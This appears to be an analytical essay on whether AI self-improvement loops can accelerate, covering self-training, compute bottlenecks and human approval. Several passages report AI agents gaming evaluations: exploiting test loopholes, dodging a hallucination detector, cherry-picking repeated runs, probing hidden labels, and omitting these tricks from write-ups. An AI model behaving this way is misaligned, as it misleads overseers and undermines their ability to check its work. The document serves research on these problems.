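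Ren found the same problem in comparisons between methods. One method typically led another by a few percentage points, less than the difference between two runs of the same method. Published rankings of self-improving agents therefore often depend on luck. The jump from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench is far too large to be explained by luck, but the smaller steps along the way may not be.

### Models trained on their own answers

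A model can improve by training on its own answers if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. For example, finding the two prime factors of 1,022,117 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that 1,009 × 1,013 is right. A model that finds the factors once in a hundred attempts can make a thousand attempts, keep the ten or so that multiply out correctly, and train on those.

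Several methods from before 2025 already used it. Liu and colleagues describe STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, filters the results and trains on what is left, then starts again. How much one round helps depends on the filter. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The share of correct answers in the new training data is:

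p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If the model is right 20 percent of the time and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, 69 percent of the training data is correct. If the model then becomes as accurate as that data, 95 percent of the next round's data is correct. But if the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the share of correct data stays at 20 percent in every round.

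### Majority votes and self-set problems

When no answer key exists, a model's most common answer to a problem can serve as a substitute. In 2022, Google researchers had a language model answer each problem many times and trained it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 74 to 82 percent.

Voting can't correct a model's most common mistakes, so training on the votes soon reaches a limit. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of a test's problems correctly 60 percent of the time. On the remaining, harder problems, it is right 30 percent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 51 percent. With enough votes, the right answer wins on every easier problem and the common mistake wins on every hard one. After training, the model scores 70 percent, but it has lost its 30 percent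 chance of solving each hard problem. Since every vote is now unanimous, another round of training would not change the model's answers.

A system can avoid running out of problems by generating its own. The best-known success is in board games, where programs that played against themselves became better than any person at Go and chess. The rules determine the winner, so self-play cannot corrupt the result. People designed the learning algorithm, and it stayed the same throughout.

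Two methods for training language models on problems they set themselves show how much the source of the answers matters. In Absolute Zero, a model writes reasoning problems as programs, and a computer runs them to get the true answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems for another copy to solve, and the solver's most common answer serves as the label. In the original R-Zero experiments, the share of correct labels fell from 79 to 63 percent in three rounds, because the problems got harder as the solver improved. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, concludes that the verifier limits how far a model can improve, and that this is why mathematics and coding came first.

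### When the model is also the judge

Most tasks have neither an answer key nor a program that can compute the answer. In 2024, researchers at Meta had a model judge its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, marked them, and was trained to prefer the ones it had marked highest. Over successive rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also had the model assess its own judgements, with the aim of improving its marking too. According to Huxiu, the judge gradually shifted towards giving high marks.

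An invented example shows how such a loop can get better and then worse. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are correct, 5 percent are wrong in a way that fools the judge, and 75 percent are obviously wrong. The judge rejects all the obviously wrong ones. If it treats the other two groups equally, the model ends up with 80 percent correct answers and stays there, while the judge sees a perfect record. Now suppose the judge slightly prefers the misleading answers, perhaps because they sound more confident, so that each of them counts twice in training:

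| Round | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The model improves greatly in the first round, but by the fourth it is back where it started. The decline was not visible in the judge's marks, so a person who relied on those marks to approve results from round 1 onwards would have approved the decline too.

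AI systems found ways to exploit their own scoring long before language models. According to Huxiu, EURISKO, a 1981 program that looked for useful rules, began adding false credits to its list of discoverers. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 writes that the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a detector for hallucinations, or invented statements, and that AIDE² reported speed-ups that weren't real. The same writer says hidden tests prevent this better than instructions not to cheat.

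Training a model on its own output also tends to reduce variety, even if the checker is perfect. If a model uses an unusual method in 1 percent of its answers and trains on 100 of them, the method has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. After a few rounds, the model may no longer produce it. The loss may not affect the score for a long time, because the common methods still work, but if improvement in round 20 requires a new idea, the model has fewer to try. Fresh data from people or experiments can restore the lost variety.

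In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), a model directly edits its own weights, the numbers inside it, without using training data. Huxiu reports that a model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and improved for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent. Smaller models achieved nothing or made themselves worse. The repair is easier to interpret as skill than as progress, since the undamaged model shows that a solution exists. The eight rounds are more relevant to the forecast because the model itself changed, and the changed model made the next edit.

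### Agents that improve training code

Training code is a good target for automation because a program can measure most of what matters, such as running time and loss. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes to them, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to speed up part of the training code for Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 percent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it may have sped up the training of its own successor. That would be a weak form of recursive self-improvement, since it would take about 70 savings of that size to halve the training time.

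Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a much simpler version that anyone with a suitable chip can run. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that in two days an agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

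Anthropic has used the same task in the speed-up test described earlier for each model release, so the test is a good measure of how the agents have changed. Within a year, the speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, or from 1.6 to 5.7 doublings, while a skilled person manages 2 doublings. The test does not show what caused the improvement between models, because Anthropic's staff may have changed the data, the training methods and the compute from one model to the next.

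Public speed contests give a better idea of what kind of improvements AI finds. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements that contestants made with the help of AI systems. The largest human contributions were more fundamental, such as Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that came out of original research in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. In a separate contest, an AI system wrote code for graphics chips that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task called the result legitimate and said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries "but executed better".

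In a similar contest with small images, Anthropic's Claude Fable model cut the record training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, after Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to improve on it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model also exploited loopholes in the test, sometimes knowingly, so people had to examine its solution to determine which part of the speed-up was genuine. A loop in which people only approve results would have to automate that check.

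Changing the learning algorithm is harder than making code faster. AI4AI-Bench, a test from August 2026, gives a coding agent one of ten research projects and four hours on a GPU to improve how the project trains its model. Daniel Vaughan's *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes the results as "sometimes, not reliably", and notes that they depended heavily on how long the agent could think. Most agents did not change the core of the algorithm.

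### Two attempts at whole research projects

In all of these experiments, people chose the problem and supplied a way to score the results. Two studies from 2026 tested what agents do when they control more of a research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. That method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the recent paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

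GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, it achieved 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model could see. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is the same selection effect as in the Polyglot example, but here the agents produced it on purpose. It matters for the forecast because anyone who approved the work based on the write-up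 would have approved a method that did not help.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. The agents had trouble making even a known idea work, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye add that today's models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

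In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also removed the fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, plus funds for graphics chips. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

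The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault, including graphics chips that kept crashing because of a missing folder. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how this would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also close to those of the human researchers.

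The problems came mostly from the agents' poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours when the results were poor, and never seriously changed direction again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Unlike the agents in Owen and Bye's test, they did not hide anything. They withdrew their stronger claims when the evidence was against them, and their final papers were honest but contributed little.

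The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which makes this a case of the generator-verifier gap. The model's own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer this critical could be used to train better researchers. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Ruling this out would require testing the reviewer on good papers as well.

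Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software does not seem to explain them. But neither study has tested the strongest models of November 2026, so the results are best read as describing what was missing in the summer of 2026.

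### How the experiments measure up

The systems that rewrite their own tools meet the most conditions for a convincing test. They ran for 80 to 100 rounds with little human help, their gains carried over to tasks outside the loop, and the Hyperagents experiment directly compared old and new improvers. However, they don't hold compute fixed, because a rewritten agent can use more of it on each task, and none has shown that late rounds gain as much as early ones. Their improvement is also limited by what the underlying model can do, because that model is frozen.

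Training a model on its own answers changes the model, which the forecast requires. This works for several rounds, and the gains can transfer to new problems, if a program or the rules of a game determine which answers are correct. When the model judges its own answers, the experiments do not meet the requirement for a fixed outside standard. They also rarely distinguish getting better at solving problems from getting better at making improvements.

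Agents that work on training code come closest to holding compute fixed, since every trial in a loop like Karpathy's has the same length. Their results are also easy to measure. But hundreds of trials by an unchanged agent still amount to one generation. AlphaEvolve is the exception, and it contributed a 1 percent saving to the next generation. People chose the target in every experiment, and in the contests and Owen and Bye's test they had to check the agent's claims by hand to know what it had achieved.

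## Whether small-scale gains survive scaling up, and how far computing power limits research

Nearly all of these experiments used small models or short training runs, because testing hundreds of changes at large scale would take too much compute. The forecast holds only if the resulting methods keep working at a much larger scale and additional AI researchers are still useful after the compute for experiments has stopped growing. These conditions are connected, because a laboratory can test many more ideas on the same chips if small experiments predict large results well.

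### A method that worked on small models

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested both halves of the first requirement. Agents developed methods on small models, and Anthropic then tried one of those methods on a commercial model. The agents had to train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model provides. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

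The weak teacher had half a billion weights and the strong student had four billion. For the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

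Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, totalling 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent. Their work cost about $18,000 in compute and model use. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they were free to invent new methods instead of only tuning known ones, and they worked longer than the two people, who would have worked 112 hours at eight hours a day.

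Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. A training run took less than two hours, and a server that held the correct labels scored the results. The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the people. The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could plan their own work, they tested an idea with little computing power before starting a full training run.

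The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Another trick was to change one prediction at a time and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. But the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the 97 percent is partly a result of practising on the test.

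Results on new data are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on a mathematics task and 47 percent on a coding task. The coding result was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second method recovered 75 percent on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

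The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 78 percent on the chat task. Nobody seems to have tested the best method at production scale.

The method that failed estimates how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of example, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues had asked the model to choose immediately between A and B, and they suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting it reason first, might have worked. This one failure is little evidence of how often small-scale discoveries transfer, but it shows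 that a method can fail because it depends on something that happened to be true of the small models.

The opposite mistake, rejecting an idea that would work at larger scale, would be harder to notice. In this study, ideas that used reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. Some of them might work on larger models, but a loop that only ran small tests would already have rejected them.

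### How much past progress depended on scale

The history of language models is a broader test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012, an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times by 2023. Most people took this to mean that researchers kept finding better algorithms, and that anyone who used them would need that much less compute.

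Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain in training efficiency on small models by removing one innovation at a time. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. When they included published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, the total was still less than 100-fold.

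They found most of the missing gain in changes that help more as compute grows. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports from these experiments that when the Transformer trained with 10^15 calculations, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match it. At 30 times that scale, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to about 10^22 calculations, which was typical of notable models in 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

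The second change was in how researchers divided compute between a larger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 put too much compute into larger models, partly because it was based on experiments with models that were too small. Researchers corrected this in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 10^22 calculations. Multiplied together, the two changes give a gain of about 1,300 times, out of the 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

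This matters for a loop on fixed compute, because an innovation like the Transformer keeps producing measured progress for years after its invention only while laboratories keep building larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over a plainer Transformer trained on the same compute stays at a factor of two.

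If half of the software doublings used to estimate r came from applying old ideas to more chips, r would be half as large once the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden lowered their own estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 for a related reason, which is that researchers would no longer have new hardware scales to explore.

The 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation, though. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the figure is right only if the trend holds across more than a further 10,000-fold increase in compute. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out changes to the data. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

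### Whether researchers need large runs to find large gains

An innovation that is useful only with a lot of compute can still be discovered with less. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, largely treats these two compute requirements as the same. His team tested several innovations on a model with 165 million weights. Those that help at every scale together made the model about 3.5 times as efficient, compared with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. He concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

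The Transformer is a poor example of this, because Gundlach and colleagues could see both its advantage and the growth of that advantage in tiny models. Josephson's other main example, multi-query attention, is better. It reduces the memory a model needs, which hardly matters in a small model but matters a lot in a large one. Its inventor introduced it in 2019 with tests mostly on small models, so the benefit wasn't obvious. A loop that kept only changes that improved a small model's score would probably have rejected it.

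Tom Davidson has answered the general argument by saying that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson thinks this overlooks how much larger small experiments have become. A small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips, which is often enough to show whether an idea gets better with scale.

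Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found more room for discoveries that need little compute. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. But this counts every innovation equally. If a few large advances account for most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the half that needed little compute might contribute fairly little. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations had doubled every year.

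A loop could partly reduce the risk of adopting gains that don't survive scaling up by testing each idea at several sizes and favouring those whose advantage grows. Tests at one, three and ten times the basic size would take 14 times the compute of the basic test, so the loop would have to try far fewer ideas.

### When researchers multiply and experiments don't

Suppose that a laboratory suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. How much faster it progresses depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

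F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable if ρ is 1, while a negative ρ means each is of limited use without the other.

Take ρ = −0.2 with equal weights, and choose units so that K, L and F all start at 1. As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, and the formula becomes 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even infinitely many researchers could speed up research by no more than 32 times:

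| Researchers | Research effort with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times |
| No limit | 32 times |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 1,024 times the original effort if ρ is −0.1, 5.7 times if ρ is −0.4, and twice if ρ is −1. It also depends on the weights. With ρ at −0.2, raising the weight on compute to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 times the original effort to 7.6 times.

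A 32-fold speed-up would still be large, but it couldn't last. If every doubling of the software level halves the progress a given effort produces, as in the earlier growth model with β at 1, five doublings would cancel a 32-fold increase in effort. Progress would be no faster than before the million researchers were added, and it would keep slowing. With any negative ρ, a loop whose experiments never get better or need less computing power could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find.

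### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down should shift strongly towards compute.

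The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of that response and equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use 2 percent more compute per researcher. Thinking and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the example with ρ = −0.2, σ is 0.83.

Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold. That would mean there is no ceiling, and a loop could accelerate on fixed compute if ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. Their second calculation gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

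The two calculations differ in what counts as an experiment. The first measures research compute. The second divides research compute by the compute used to train the laboratory's models, which gives the number of experiments the laboratory can run near the size of its best model. Suppose a laboratory's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. It can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model.

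Measured this way, experiments became more expensive between 2014 and 2024, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. A company that spends a larger share of its money on something as its price rises presumably has no good substitute for it. The same spending therefore implies that researchers can replace compute in the first calculation but not in the second.

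The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points and no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second calculation can't show what laboratories do when that number changes. One reader worked out that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 together at about $30 million, although the company spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error that stayed proportionally the same every year wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but there is no reason to expect the error to be that consistent.

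The first calculation has somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if the calculation described research correctly. So, as after the weak-to-strong study, the main issue is still whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. If they do, a shortage of compute is much less serious.

### What happens to r

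A σ of exactly 1 lies between these extremes. There is no ceiling in this case, but additional researchers are worth less:

F = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

Here ε is the exponent that the proposed experiment with random compute budgets would measure. At the usual estimate of two thirds, a thousand times as many researchers produce only ten times as much research effort. As explained earlier, this cuts r to a third of its value, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for subfields of AI become 0.4 to 0.6.

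A separate calculation uses OpenAI's growth after 2022 instead of counts of published papers. On a logarithmic scale, the company's compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. With weights of two thirds for compute and one third for staff, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, while software efficiency grew by 1.1. This gives an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow, and about 0.3 when compute is fixed.

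Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem, lowering r from 4 to 3. Dividing it by three instead would have lowered their final estimate from 1.2 to well below 1. The choice of correction therefore matters more than most of the data behind r, and there is little evidence for either correction. The larger one also assumes that a fixed number of chips always produces the same amount of experimental information. Those who think the loop could still accelerate mostly reject this assumption, because AI researchers might choose better experiments or find ways to run each one with less computing power.

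### Choosing better experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the first possibility directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. This separates research taste in designing and interpreting experiments from programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

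The result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

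In the production function, a researcher who gets 2.3 times as much out of each hour of chip time effectively has 2.3 times as much compute. This would raise the ceiling in the example from 32 to about 74. A single improvement in taste only raises the ceiling, but taste that kept improving would keep raising it. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. The AI models they tested came from companies whose compute was growing, so the trend doesn't show how fast taste would improve in a self-improvement loop with fixed compute.

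Other results from the same study support the forecast less. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have improved much more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. However, the experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

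The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much their scores varied from run to run, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping these repeats would worsen the selection problem that Ren found in self-improvement loops.

Every task also had a clear score, which research on leading models rarely has. In a harder version of four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the models how they would be scored. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can get more information out of small experiments. But all of its experiments ran on one chip, so it doesn't test whether that information holds for large models.

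One part of the study comes close to measuring how well thinking replaces experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for the results. It wrote down numerical predictions, decided in advance when it would stop an experiment, and read more widely. This appeared to cut the experiment compute it needed by a factor of 1.38, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no benefit. Total cost rose by 53 percent. If total compute were fixed, the extra thinking would also have to run on chips that could have run experiments.

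### Making experiments cheaper

Better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1, as in the original model, which had no limit on compute.

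This argument works only if the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed for thinking. It may not, because thinking uses inference while most experiments train a model, and the same improvements don't necessarily help both. If ρ is negative, whichever input grows more slowly will eventually limit progress. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues add to this doubt, since training became thousands of times as efficient at large scale but less than 100 times at small scale, where a loop would run most of its experiments.

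The savings also disappear if the laboratory uses them to make its test models more capable, since each experiment then takes as much compute as before. To benefit, it would have to keep its test models at the same level of ability while it developed better methods, then use those methods on a large model. The forecast describes almost exactly this plan. The plan avoids the shortage of compute, but it depends on small-scale methods working at large scale, the kind of transfer that failed on Claude Sonnet 4.

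### Capability and efficiency

The forecast allows the system to become either more reliable or more capable, but these improvements may not be interchangeable on fixed compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. He defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. Better quality on those tasks counts as efficiency, so greater reliability mostly does too. He shows that a self-improvement loop on fixed compute needs both kinds of improvement.

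Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, which can do half the tasks in AI research. A new model can do nearly all the tasks but needs as many chips per researcher, so the laboratory still has 1,000 AI researchers. They now have to cover almost twice as many tasks. Research speeds up at first because people no longer hold back the other half of the tasks. After that, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while the workforce stays the same size.

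Efficiency alone fails for a different reason. If the share of tasks that AI can do stays fixed, the laboratory ends up with an enormous AI workforce waiting for people to finish the rest. Tadepalli gives the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce, compared with people working without AI:

maximum research output = (1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ describes how well one research task can replace another, and his central value is 0.61. If people have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most 5.9 times as productive. If they have to do a tenth, the limit is about 370 times. Amdahl's law gives a limit of only ten times for a job that is one-tenth indivisible, but this model's limit is higher because tasks can partly replace one another. The loop can get past these limits only by automating more tasks.

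Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth of AI's output per unit of compute by the growth of research staff. For capability, he uses the growth of time horizons to estimate how fast the share of tasks only people can do is shrinking. He counts only 46 percent of that growth, the share one study attributes to better software, because the rest came from more compute.

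| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Headlines about AI solving harder problems and working on longer tasks are mostly about capability, which already seems to be growing fast enough.

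Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome in his model, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. However, the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. If experiments are also a bottleneck, a loop could meet both of his conditions and still slow down.

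## What people contribute when they only approve

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the whole loop. In the forecast, the only such task left is occasional approval. Approval can prevent serious mistakes, but it gives the system very little information about what to do next. It also works only while the person can tell a good result from a bad one.

### How much a yes or no conveys

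Information theory measures messages in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a person approves a share p of results, each decision carries on average this many bits:

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A person who only approves or rejects results conveys at most 1 bit of information per decision on average, and reaches that maximum only by approving half of them. Someone who approves 19 results in 20 conveys about 0.29 bits per decision, and someone who approves everything conveys none.

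A choice among n options conveys at most log₂(n) bits. Goals and demonstrations convey far more. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next, and the table assumes the same rate for code:

| Human input | Example | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Accepting or rejecting a new version | At most 1 bit |
| Choice | Picking one of eight experiments | At most 3 bits |
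| Goal | A 20-word instruction | About 100 bits |
| Demonstration | 200 lines of working code | About 6,000 bits |

Suppose the next version of a training program takes 6,000 bits to describe. A researcher who only approves or rejects it contributes at most one of those bits. The system has to get the rest from its training data, the earlier code and the verifier's scores. Over 50 generations with one decision each, the researcher adds at most 50 bits, about as much information as a ten-word sentence. If the researcher accepts 19 versions in 20, the total is about 14 bits, as much as three random letters.

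A "no" is only one bit of information, but it can stop a full-scale training run. It doesn't specify what the system should do instead, though. If only one of a million designs is good, a person reviewing them one at a time will need about half a million decisions on average to find it. The verifier therefore has to narrow the candidates to a few before a person reviews them.

A person's approval also covers only what they have seen. Someone who accepts a 5,000-line change after reading a one-page summary has mostly approved the summary. In Owen and Bye's test, one agent's summary left out the repeated runs that had inflated its score.

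### Agents that predict approval

The main theoretical account of a system guided by human approval is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" agents, an alternative to giving an AI system a goal. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after long reflection, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the notation of *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action a that maximises V(a), the overseer's rating of a on reflection. A goal-directed agent would instead maximise a utility function U, which scores outcomes.

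The overseer doesn't have to be present for every action, because the agent can predict most of the ratings. A commenter in *recent ai safety work* points out that approval is binary, so ordinary statistical methods could predict it from past decisions. Rejections may be scarce, though. If a person accepts 19 results in 20, a record of 1,000 decisions contains only 50 examples of what the person doesn't want.

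Christiano mainly argues that mistakes would do less damage with approval-directed agents. If developers give a powerful agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the problem from them. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent does careless work, which people would soon notice. The agent could also correct flaws in its own design, or switch to a better overseer, if the current one would approve.

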